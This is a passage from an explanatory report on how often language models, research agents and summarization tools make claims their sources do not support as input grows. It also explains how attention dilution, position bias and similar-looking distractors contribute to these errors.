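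Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B had fabrication rates, converted from accuracy, of 0.3% at 32,000 tokens, 0.5% at 128,000 and 0.3% at 200,000. GPT-5.4's rates were 1.6%, 0.4% and 0.7%. Both models were set to reason before answering. The rate for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, rose from 1.5% to 7.1%, and the rate for GLM 4.6 again rose sharply, from 8.3% to 69.5%. Across all the models, average accuracy on the probe questions fell by 2.8% at 128,000 tokens and by 9.8% at 200,000. Evidently, a model doesn't have to invent more as its input grows, at least up to 200,000 tokens, but many do.

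There is less evidence beyond 200,000 tokens. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, planted invented facts in Balzac novels condensed to between 10% and 100% of the length each model accepts. GPT-5 mini, which was also one of the four models tested, scored faithfulness on a scale where 100% means no fabrications. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 86.5% over all lengths and scored 86.0% at 1 million tokens, so it did about as badly on short inputs as on long ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 83.2% but scored 78.0% at its limit of about 175,000 tokens.

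Their results also show that a model can fabricate less by declining to answer more often. At its limit of 272,000 tokens, GPT-5 mini had a faithfulness score of 73%. The score rose to 90% when the prompt told it to say it did not know when the text lacked the answer. However, its accuracy on facts stated in the text fell from 89% to 72%, a loss that the faithfulness scores alone would not reveal.

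*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026), from the industry-analysis site AIMultiple, tested newer closed models on 204 claims about figures that a company's earnings call never mentioned. One claim gave a number for the carbon emissions of the software company DocuSign. Besides the call, the input contained other documents, many of which discussed similar figures for other companies. The only correct response was "not mentioned". With 1 million tokens of input, GPT-5.5 gave it 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 67.2%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4% with 850,000 tokens.

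Each model ran at only one length, so the scores can't show whether longer input made any model worse. The scoring is also harsh, because a model that answered "no" to the DocuSign claim got no credit. The scoring assumed that the model had imagined a different figure, but it may only have meant that the call did not support the claim. Claude Fable 5 got every question right, but it searched a file with software tools instead of reading the whole text in its context window. There seems to be no comparable test of the models released in autumn 2026.

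### Larger losses when answers combine documents

Longer input reduces accuracy more on questions that draw on several documents (combined questions) than on questions about a single document. In the March study, Roig found that Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 93% of both kinds correctly at 32,000 tokens. At 200,000, it answered 82% of the single-document questions correctly but only 61% of the combined ones. Lewis reports the same pattern for newer models. Their accuracy on combined questions fell by an average of 16.5% at 128,000 tokens and 25.6% at 200,000, about twice the loss on single-document questions. Even GPT-5.4, which barely fabricated at any length, fell from 98.3% to 94.3%.

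Roig does not count these errors as hallucinations, because a wrong total can result from a missed document or faulty arithmetic as well as from invention. That distinction makes sense for diagnosing a model but matters less to the reader of a summary. If a landlord has 17 leases and the summary lists 14, the claim is ungrounded whatever the cause. The fabrication rate excludes such errors, although they grow faster with input length than the errors it counts.

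On the other hand, a question about a total forces the model to give one, while a summary can leave the count out or say "several leases", which is vaguer but may be true. So if a model loses a fifth or a quarter of its accuracy on combined questions, that does not mean the same share of a summary's claims becomes wrong.

### Summaries of longer articles

The fabrication rate doesn't carry over directly to summaries either, and Roig warns that rates may differ for summarization. A probe question implies that something exists and asks for a detail about it, whereas a summary request usually lets the model choose what to mention. The summary request most like a probe question is one about a topic that the documents never discuss.

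One dataset in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* pairs 4,188 scientific papers with news articles about them for general readers, which the study treats as human summaries. The study compares these with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a faithfulness scale from 1 to 5, the human summaries led by 0.26 points for the shortest third of papers, 0.35 for the middle third and 0.57 for the longest.

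The five models themselves appear to have given the ratings, since the breakdown belongs to the part of the study that uses LLM judges. Each judge saw the paper and six unlabeled summaries in random order, and the team discarded each judge's scores for its own summary. The judges agreed with human raters on which of two summaries was more faithful in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the judge. That check pooled papers of all lengths, so the judges may be less reliable on the longest ones.

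The human summaries' lead over the models' grew by 0.31 points on a scale of 1 to 5, less than a tenth of the range. The team reports only the difference, so the models' scores may have fallen, the human scores may have risen, or both. Longer papers may also differ from shorter ones in subject and difficulty. Each summary covers a single paper, which is usually far shorter than 100,000 tokens.

In the same dataset, the judges' ratings are also a poor guide to the number of ungrounded claims. The team ran four automatic checkers that split each summary into claims and looked for support in the paper alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human summaries averaged 0.69 and the models' summaries between 0.72 and 0.75. By the strict definition, the human summaries were less grounded, even though the judges rated them as more faithful. The team attributes this to people adding correct background that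 the paper doesn't contain when they write for a general audience. A wider gap in the ratings for longer papers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models added more unsupported claims.

For summaries of several news articles on the same event, the checkers did score the human writers higher, at 0.82 against 0.74 to 0.76 for the models. The team did not break those results down by length.

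## How often do reports built from many sources make unsupported claims?

In tests of research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations, the cited pages supported between a quarter and four fifths of the claims attached to them. In two tools in everyday use, automatic checks flagged about 11% and 12% of claims as unsupported. Many of these failures are faulty citations rather than invented claims. The studies count failures differently, so comparing their rates directly would be misleading. One study found that the share of supported claims fell sharply when agents could search more, though the size of the drop is uncertain.

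### How a research agent writes a report

In the experiments of Belem and colleagues and of Roig, the models received a fixed set of documents. A research agent has to find its own. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source systems that divide this work among several calls to language models:

- A planner turns the question into an outline. Only one of the three systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, has a separate planner.
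- A searcher retrieves web pages and reduces them to extracts or short summaries.
- Researchers read this material and write notes with citations.
- A writer, which the study calls the orchestrator, assembles the notes into a report and edits it.

Some agents also have a reviewer that criticizes the draft. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reviewer often sees the same evidence as the writer. When it does, it can confirm that the report agrees with the notes, but it won't catch errors in the notes.

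The writer works mainly from notes and summaries, so an ungrounded claim can enter long before the report exists. In one of Hirsch and colleagues' examples, a search service summarized pages about a US Space Force office that coordinates activity between the Earth and the Moon. The summary added that the office would share its tracking data with NASA and others through joint databases, which none of the pages stated. A researcher model faithfully copied this claim into its notes and attached the pages' addresses. The writer was also faithful to what it received, and its final report mentioned "plans to integrate tracking data" into shared databases and cited three real articles.

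Vaguer wording can also hide a fabricated claim. In another example, a researcher model made up a procedure for scheduling Google's cloud software, including commands that don't appear in the official documentation it cited. The writer reduced this to a general statement that such scheduling is possible and kept the citation.

### Where the mistakes begin

Hirsch and colleagues ran the three systems on 20 research questions and used an LLM judge to check whether each sentence's citations supported it. If they didn't, the judge compared the sentence with the material the writer had received. The judge stopped there if the writer had added something or mishandled a citation. Otherwise, it repeated the test on the note the sentence came from, and so on back to the web pages.

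In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the writer, 14.8% with the researchers and none with the planner. Yet when the team sampled each role's output separately, 71% of the researchers' sentences contained mistakes, compared with 31% of the writer's. The researchers account for a small share of the final errors partly because many of their faulty notes never reach the report. The tracing method also undercounts their errors. It starts with the writer and stops at the first mistake, so if the writer distorts a claim that was already wrong, the error is attributed to the writer.

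Most of the writer's mistakes in AI-Q were citation errors. It left out citations, copied only some of them, or relied on a note that had none. The table separates these errors from content that the model's input did not support. The last column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the share of sentences that failed the citation check by the share of errors that were unsupported content.

| System | Sentences supported by their citations | Errors that were unsupported content | Estimated share of sentences with unsupported content |
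|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

MS-Agent looks far worse than AI-Q when judged by its citations, but it probably added less unsupported content. Some of its reports cited the system's internal notes, which a reader can't open, and the team disregarded those citations. TrajectoryKit, which runs every role on a small open-weight model, often attached invented statistics to real sources. The estimates may be too low, because a claim taken from an uncited note counts as a citation error even if no web page supports it. They are also rough, because one sentence can have several errors.

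In the study, summaries of single pages had mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences for MS-Agent and 14.9% for TrajectoryKit. AI-Q's search summaries, which cover up to three pages at once, had mistakes in 62.0%. This fits the idea that combining sources causes errors, but a different model wrote each set of summaries, so the number of pages may not explain the difference. The judge is also imperfect, matching human annotators' labels on 76% of 50 AI-Q sentences.

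The team then gave AI-Q's writer short extracts from individual pages instead of the researchers' notes. Over 50 questions, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Simply telling the writer not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so chance could account for much of either gain.

### Working links and unsupported claims

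*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. Software paired each sentence of a report with its citations and fetched the cited pages. The team then checked whether each link worked, and LLM judges decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic. The rate at which cited pages supported the claims was much lower, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 reached only 48%, although its links almost never failed. The lowest rate of all was 24%, for the open-weight model OSS-120B, which produced a cited report for only 40% of the questions. Checking that a citation leads to a relevant page is therefore a poor test of whether the page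 supports the claim.

The scoring rules probably make support look lower than it is. When a passage ends with a citation, the software applies it to all the preceding sentences that have none. If a paragraph about hospital A has four sentences and one link at the end, the linked page must support all four, although the link may have been intended only for the last. The judge also rejects claims it is uncertain about. But it accepts facts that are merely "consistent" with the source, which is more lenient than requiring support.

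In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) split reports into atomic claims and checked each against its own citations. Across four research agents and three sets of questions, the cited pages supported 63% to 83% of the claims that had citations. When uncited claims were included, only 29% to 65% of all claims had support from a cited page. OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research had the largest gap on one set, with support for 64% of its cited claims but only 29% of all its claims, which implies that fewer than half of its claims had a citation. An uncited claim may still come from a page the agent read, but readers can't tell whether it does.

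Asking agents to revise their reports can leave cited claims less well supported. Chen and colleagues told the agents to reflect on their reports and revise them, without naming any fault. For Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, support for cited claims fell from 72–76% to 8–16%. For the other three agents, it fell by 2 to 10 percentage points.

### Support falls as the agent searches more

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much research an agent could do by capping its tool calls (requests to outside software, such as web searches) at seven levels from 2 to 150. The table shows the share of cited claims that the judge found supported.

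| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper describes an average fall in support of about 42%, by which it means percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 62 points, or 79% of its starting level, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22 points, or 28%. Most of GPT-5.4's decline came in two steps, between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150, while Claude's was gradual and had nearly stopped by 50 calls.

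Scores for links and topics stayed above 92% at every level, so the agents were still finding relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models had more trouble reporting the facts accurately as the amount of material increased.

The size of the fall is uncertain because the study covers two models and does not give the number of claims behind each percentage. The percentages show only the minimum possible number. A score of 78.6% requires at least 14 claims, while 80.0% could come from only five. GPT-5.4's scores at 100 calls could come from as few as 43 claims, and Claude's at 70 calls from as few as 47. The true numbers may be several times larger, but each row could rest on a handful of reports. The main comparison may also use fewer than the 130 questions the study names, because every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions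 per model.

Reports written with different numbers of tool calls may not be comparable either. An agent can look up a few prominent facts with two calls, but with 150 it may attempt detailed comparisons that are harder to get right, or write longer passages that end in a single citation. The results do not adjust for length or difficulty.

The checking could also have caused part of the decline. For the topic check, the team cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The paper mentions no such cut for the fact check, but if the judge saw the same shortened text, it would have rejected correct claims from further down the page. Such errors would contribute to the decline only if they became more common with deeper research, which they might. The team, all from the consultancy PwC, reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand but doesn't report how often they agreed with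 them.

Still, support fell at nearly every step for both models, so a real decline is more likely than not. The drop to 17% is much less certain, because more than half of GPT-5.4's loss had occurred by 10 calls and a third came at the last step.

### More sources or more of each source

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) found that a language model became more faithful to its sources when given more text. The model, a version of Qwen3, has 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), few enough to run on a laptop. It used a fixed collection of scientific papers to write cited reports on 63 research questions.

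Chaganti varied how many characters of each source the model saw while writing, which he calls exposure. With 400 characters of each retrieved paper, about 65 words, the cited papers supported 45% of the cited claims. That share rose to 55% with 800 characters and 58% with 1,500. Under a second automatic judge, the share rose similarly, from 44% to 61%.

Chaganti varied exposure, meaning how much of the same papers the model saw, while Onweller and colleagues let agents collect more material, so the results don't contradict each other. An agent might do better with longer extracts from five papers but worse with extracts from fifty.

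Once the context window is full, a system can add sources only by showing less of each one. Chaganti's model had a window of 8,192 tokens, of which the report could take 2,000. That leaves about 6,000 tokens, or some 24,000 characters, for instructions and sources, which is enough for at most 16 sources at 1,500 characters each or about 60 at 400 characters. This tradeoff could explain why support falls with more research, but neither study varied the number of sources separately from the amount shown of each.

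In Chaganti's test, the model always saw the beginning of a paper, so 400 characters covered little more than the title and the start of the abstract. The gain may therefore come from reaching more informative parts of the paper rather than from the amount of text. Chaganti also cites an earlier test on Chinese web pages in which full pages led to worse citations than short, selected extracts. Even when the small model saw the most text, about 42% of its cited claims still lacked support.

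Support at 1,500 characters stayed at 58% when Chaganti replaced the search results with papers that human authors had cited on the same question. With the second judge, support was slightly higher for the human-chosen papers, at 65% against 61%.

### Google's AI Overviews

Far more people see Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above ordinary search results, than use research agents. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026) entered 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews, which cited a median of eight pages each. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 atomic claims and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages.

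It found 11.0% of the claims unsupported. No cited page mentioned the fact in 7.0% of the claims, a page contradicted the claim in 2.7%, and the pages contradicted one another in 1.4%.

The rate depends partly on the method. The team did not collect text from YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, although many overviews cite them. If those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cite them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also changed between the overview and the check, which made correct claims look wrong.

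However, the 11.0% excludes another 4.4% of claims that had only vague support. In one example, an overview gave a finishing time for the 2026 Oscars that a source had given for the 2025 ceremony, which makes the claim ungrounded by a strict definition. Counting all of these claims as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4%.

The unsupported claims seem to cluster in some overviews. If errors were independent, an error rate of 11% and 13 claims per overview would mean that 78% of overviews contain at least one unsupported claim. The actual share was 58%, though some of the difference is because overviews vary in length.

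This second way of counting helps explain a more alarming figure. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) describes an analysis of 4,326 overviews by the AI company Oumi, first reported by The New York Times. The share of accurate answers rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

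Oumi's 56% is a share of answers, so the closest figure from Xu and colleagues is the 58% of overviews with at least one unsupported claim, rather than the 11% of all claims that were unsupported. The questions and methods differ, but the two results are much closer than they first appear. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports Google's objection that the test questions Oumi used contain errors. That objection matters more for the accuracy figures than for whether a linked page supports an answer.

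Xu and colleagues' results by topic don't clearly show that support falls as the number of citations rises. Health overviews cited a median of 11 pages and had the highest support, at 95%, while shopping overviews cited a median of 10 and had some of the lowest. The topics differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

### Summaries of hospital records

The 12% figure for hospital records comes from a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, which Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarizes. They studied a tool in Epic's patient-record software that a group of seven hospitals used to summarize patients' notes. An automatic detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 facts and flagged 11.79% of them, or about seven of the 60 facts in an average summary.

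Yesil Science calls the flagged facts fabricated, but the rate doesn't show how many were invented and how many distorted something in the notes. In a check of five summaries, the detector's labels differed from physicians' on about 3% of the facts. If the detector was wrong that often throughout, and always in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as 9% or as high as 15%.

On average, the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. The 12% therefore comes from summaries of a small selection, and it might be higher or lower if the tool read the whole record. An earlier Epic tool, described in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, was designed to summarize a subset of notes because it could handle only 8,192 tokens in total. Of 385 pairs of summaries that the newer tool generated for the same request, only 38% had the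 same meaning.

Physicians in a Stanford pilot reported far fewer hallucinations. According to TechTarget, they found hallucinations in 2% of 100 AI-written discharge summaries, but they recorded inaccuracies separately, in another 20%. They gave feedback on whole summaries, while the detector in the seven-hospital study checked every fact. A doctor reading a plausible summary may well miss an error that a systematic check would find.

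## Why do models lose track of their sources as the input grows?

Longer input spreads a model's attention over more text and contains more passages that resemble the relevant one. Accuracy also depends on where the relevant passage appears in the input, and some models do worse on long input even when the extra text is blank. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed one of these factors and measured the effect, but nearly all of it is from question answering and search. The main experiments on summaries test the effect of position, and their results are mixed.

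### Attention as a weighted average

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks whose layers pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For the token being processed, a head gives each token i that the model has read or written so far a relevance score sᵢ. The softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

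wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Each token also has a value vᵢ, a list of numbers that represents its content. The head's output is the weighted average of these values, w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

No weight can be exactly zero, so every irrelevant token takes a small share. Suppose that one relevant token scores 8 and n others all score 0. The relevant token's weight is

e^8 / (e^8 + n)

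Since e^8 is about 2,981, the relevant token's weight is 75% among 1,000 other tokens, 23% among 10,000 and 3% among 100,000. With 100,000 others, the output consists almost entirely of irrelevant content, although the relevant token still has by far the highest score. It would need a score of 12.6 to keep a weight of 75%.

This is only an illustration, because a real model has many heads in many layers, and training can give some of them much larger gaps between scores. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the heads of two small Google models processing about 4,000 tokens of code. The average gap was just under 6 in both models, but the largest was 14.8 in Gemma 2B and 32.7 in Gemma 7B. A token that scored 14.8 higher than each of 100,000 others could keep 96%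 of the weight.

Veličković and colleagues also proved that no softmax head can keep its attention concentrated on a few tokens as the input grows indefinitely. A model's finite vocabulary keeps the head's scores within a fixed range, so each token's weight must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. The proof doesn't show that attention becomes this diffuse within the context windows people use. For a head with a wide range of scores, it could take many millions of tokens.

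### Dilution in a model that searches its input

The clearest measurements of this dilution come from a search task. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the document in its input that best answers a question. They measured how much of one attention layer's output came from the right document. The share was 91% with 500 documents, 19% with 2,500 and 1% with 10,000 (about a million tokens). The total output shrank by only about a third, so content from irrelevant documents had mostly replaced the relevant content.

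The model's success rate on questions from MS MARCO, a standard search collection, fell from 95.8% to 0.2% over the same range. Some attention heads still located the right document when the model failed to name it. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked the right document first for 33% of the questions, but the model named it for only 19%.

To test whether dilution caused the failures, the team changed the attention mechanism. One change came from *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025), which proposes multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length. In the example above, if the factor is 1 at 1,000 tokens, it is 1.67 at 100,000. The relevant token's score then rises from 8 to 13.3, and its weight rises from 3% to 86%. In the search model, this scaling raised the success rate with 10,000 documents from 0.2%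 to about 17%. Passing only the 256 best-scoring documents to the later layers raised it to 18.8%.

These gains are good evidence that dilution caused much of the collapse in this model. But dilution can't explain the whole decline, because a conventional search model that encodes each document separately, and so can't spread its attention across them, also fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. The task itself became harder, since the larger sets contained more documents that resembled the right answer. With 500 documents, most questions had none of their 24 chosen look-alikes in the input, while with 10,000 they had all of them.

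Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. This drop is close to the search model's, so the look-alikes may have contributed to it as much as dilution did. Gollapudi and colleagues could not inspect Gemini's attention.

Other remedies replace softmax. The function in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. A fixed number of relevant tokens can then keep their weight at any input length, if their scores exceed the others by a fixed margin. *DashAttention* (2026) points out that dilution can return in systems that first select parts of the input by averaging softmax weights from several heads.

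### The beginning, the middle and the end

Models tend to use text at the beginning and end of the input better than text in the middle, a form of position bias known as "lost in the middle". This is partly because the design of transformers gives the first and last tokens advantages that tokens in the middle lack. A token can draw only on tokens before it, so the first tokens influence the processing of everything that follows. Each layer also adds its output to what it received, which preserves the content of the last token.

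*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives a U-shaped curve of influence from these two features, with tokens at the start and end of the input having more influence than those in the middle, and shows that it exists before training begins. Chowdhury does not claim that training can't overcome this bias. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) also accounts for positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position. Its predictions closely matched the measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset.

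*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024), the main study of position bias in summaries, examined summaries from six datasets of news articles, scientific papers and synthetic documents. Four datasets had five documents or sections per input, DiverseSumm, a news collection, had 10, and SummHay had 100. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral. MiniCheck, a small detector, scored how well the documents supported each summary sentence.

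A summary that barely mentions one of its source documents will match that document poorly, even if every claim about it is correct. Wan and colleagues therefore had to separate faithfulness from coverage, meaning how much the summary draws on each document. They matched each sentence to the document that supported it best and used only that score. If a summary had five sentences, each fully supported by a different one of five documents, it would look only 20% faithful when compared with any single document, but would score 100% under their method.

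The method works less well for claims that combine documents. For example, "Three of the five reports describe nurse shortages" would get a low score because no single report supports it. The method also assigns an invented sentence to whichever document gives the highest score, even though the sentence has no source.

On four of the six datasets, summary sentences about the middle documents were generally less faithful than those about the first or last. On DiverseSumm, faithfulness followed more of a straight-line trend across document positions. On SummHay, GPT-4o and Claude were less faithful to the middle documents, while Gemini was more faithful to them. These are correlations, and the documents' content may explain some of them. In ArXiv and PubMed, the "documents" are sections of a single paper, so the middle ones may be harder to summarize.

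Changing the order of the same documents is a better test. The team did this with GPT-4o on five of the datasets, placing the documents most similar to a reference summary first, in the middle or last. MiniCheck compared the summary with each document separately, so any position bias in the detector could not affect the scores. The table shows faithfulness scores out of 100.

| Dataset | Original order | Most relevant first | Most relevant in the middle | Most relevant last |
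|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle position was the worst for only two datasets, MultiNews and MultiXScience. For ArXiv and PubMed it was the best, though by about a point or less. The original order in MultiNews and MultiXScience is random, so it should score somewhere between the other three orders, but it scored higher than all of them. This suggests that differences of two or three points may be chance. The 22-point gap in SummHay is much harder to attribute to chance. Order therefore affects the faithfulness of some summaries, but the experiment doesn't show that the middle is always the worst position.

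### Faithfulness that falls and then recovers

Wan and colleagues also had models summarize one document, then two, and so on, for every dataset except SummHay. On PubMed and ArXiv, faithfulness fell as they added documents, then began to recover. On MultiNews, it rose steadily for most models. The team's explanation is that beyond a certain length, the models concentrate on the last documents and summarize those more faithfully.

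That explanation is plausible but untested. The scoring could also produce a recovery, because each sentence gets the score of its best match among all the documents. More documents mean more chances of a good match, just as a longer list of insights lowered the measured hallucination rate in Belem and colleagues' experiment.

*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shift towards the end of the input, but at greater lengths. The researchers placed a short relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text and asked six open-weight models about it. Passages in the middle were at the greatest disadvantage when the input filled up to half of the context window. Beyond that, the advantage of the beginning faded while the advantage of the end remained.

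This finding fits the SummHay result, where GPT-4o was by far the most faithful when the most relevant documents came last. SummHay inputs average 88,000 words, or roughly 117,000 tokens, which nearly fills GPT-4o's 128,000-token window. The finding doesn't explain the recovery on ArXiv, where even the full inputs averaged under 6,000 words and filled about 6% of that window.

Newer models show much less position bias when answering simple questions. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five positions for the one document containing the answer among 20 documents. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Older models varied far more. GPT-3.5, for example, lost over 20 points when the answer was in the middle. With 500 questions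 per position, some of the remaining gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance.

Performance varied less with the position of the right document when DeepSeek's models reasoned before answering, but DeepSeek-V4 without reasoning still had a gap of 6.2 points in Arabic. Li and colleagues also drew the other 19 documents at random, which makes the right one easier to find than it would be among reports on the same subject. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual set of tests with long documents, still found the lowest accuracy in the middle for tasks involving words and paragraphs, but most models did best there when they had to fill in a missing sentence.

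### Worse answers when the extra text is blank

Longer input can also hurt performance when a model can find everything it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could repeat the relevant text word for word.

One study used four tasks: adding three of 50 listed numbers, solving school mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and writing short programs. The researchers split each problem into the evidence and the question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays by the investor Paul Graham between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question exactly. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited both exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, as many as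 with short input, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

The recital shows that the model could find the evidence when asked to, but it doesn't prove that the model used the evidence when solving the problem, because it solved the problem in a different run.

Three further tests removed possible explanations:

- **Spaces instead of essays.** The text between the evidence and the question was blank, so it contained nothing to confuse the model. With 30,000 spaces, the two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, still lost at least 7% on every task.
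- **Evidence beside the question.** The spaces came first, so the distance between the evidence and the question stayed the same. Accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.
- **Masked padding.** The team blocked all attention to the padding, leaving only the evidence and the question available. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy fell by between 8 and 50 points, depending on the model and task.

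The masked test rules out dilution, because the padding received no attention. But it left the evidence far from the question, and models may handle such distances badly if they were rare in training. Moving the evidence beside the question removed the distance, but the model could still attend to the padding spaces. No single test excluded both explanations, so the claim that length alone harms performance is slightly too strong. The results are still causal evidence, because the problems were the same and only the padding changed.

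A model can lose a fact it has just stated. In one case, the problem gave x1 = 100 and x2 = x1, then asked for x3 = x2 + 46. The model correctly answered 146 with no padding. With 25,000 spaces of padding, it wrote that x2 equals 100, then concluded three steps later that it did not have the value of x2.

The larger closed models' scores fell less when Du and colleagues tested them with spaces. At 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points depending on the task, while Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 and gained 6 on the mathematics problems. The team did not run the recital test on closed models, which sometimes refused to repeat long passages. None of the tasks involved summaries, but a model that miscounts facts it can quote could also write "four of the five reports" when the number is three.

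### Facts from the wrong document

A summary of similar documents can attach a real fact to the wrong source, like the scanner that moved from hospital D to hospital B. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues produced this kind of error in a simple test, reported in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026). They hid a fact in passages from a novel along with several decoys, which were sentences in the same form with different values. GPT-4o found the right value in all 10 trials with 100 surrounding sentences, but in only 8 of 10 trials each with 300, 500 and 1,000. In all six failures, it gave a decoy value rather than inventing one.

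Their explanation also involves attention scores, but the problem is one strong competitor rather than many weak ones. Suppose the scores of irrelevant passages vary independently and follow a normal distribution. The highest of 1,000 such scores will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 100,000 about 4.4. The relevant passage must therefore score further above that average as the input grows. Ghaffari and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, the lead it needs grows roughly with the square root of log N, where N is the number of competing passages. Real scores are not independent, and the team did not measure attention in the models they tested.

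They also kept the length constant, at 300 records and about 20,000 tokens, and changed only the type of distraction. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated, or covered the same field but different attributes. When all the records followed the same template but described different entities, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant.

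Records about people with the same surname caused almost no errors in these two models, so a shared format may be more confusing than a shared name. This matters for inspection reports because inspectors usually fill in the same form for every hospital.

The effect was smaller in tests with real documents. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, asked 270 questions about long documents, with each document presented alone or with two or four others. The added documents were either on a similar topic or chosen at random from documents of similar length.

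| Model | Source alone | With four similar documents | With four random documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

Similar documents lowered gpt-5-mini's scores significantly more than random ones did when the team combined the results for two and four added documents. Gemini's scores hardly changed. Levy and colleagues had also found related passages more harmful than random ones, but the effect depends on the model. Luo and colleagues counted refusals as errors, so their scores don't measure how often a model took a fact from the wrong document.

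Reasoning before answering doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), reasoning models became less accurate and reasoned for longer as the distracting text became more similar to the question. This is a correlation, because the team grouped existing questions by similarity, and the groups may also have differed in difficulty. But reasoning did help DeepSeek-V3.2 on 65 questions in the study by Li and colleagues. In 38% of the cases they analyzed, the model without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents.

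In longer writing, there are examples of models confusing sources, but little evidence of what causes it. Experts who reviewed answers about scholarly papers for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) listed "reference confusion", or mixing up sources and their content, as a type of error. *REPAIR* (2026) describes a model that had to write a search query for a document about an obesity device, with other medical documents in the prompt. The model added diabetes to the query. The word may have come from the other documents or from the model's training, since obesity and diabetes often appear together. Removing the other documents and repeating the request many times would help separate the two explanations.

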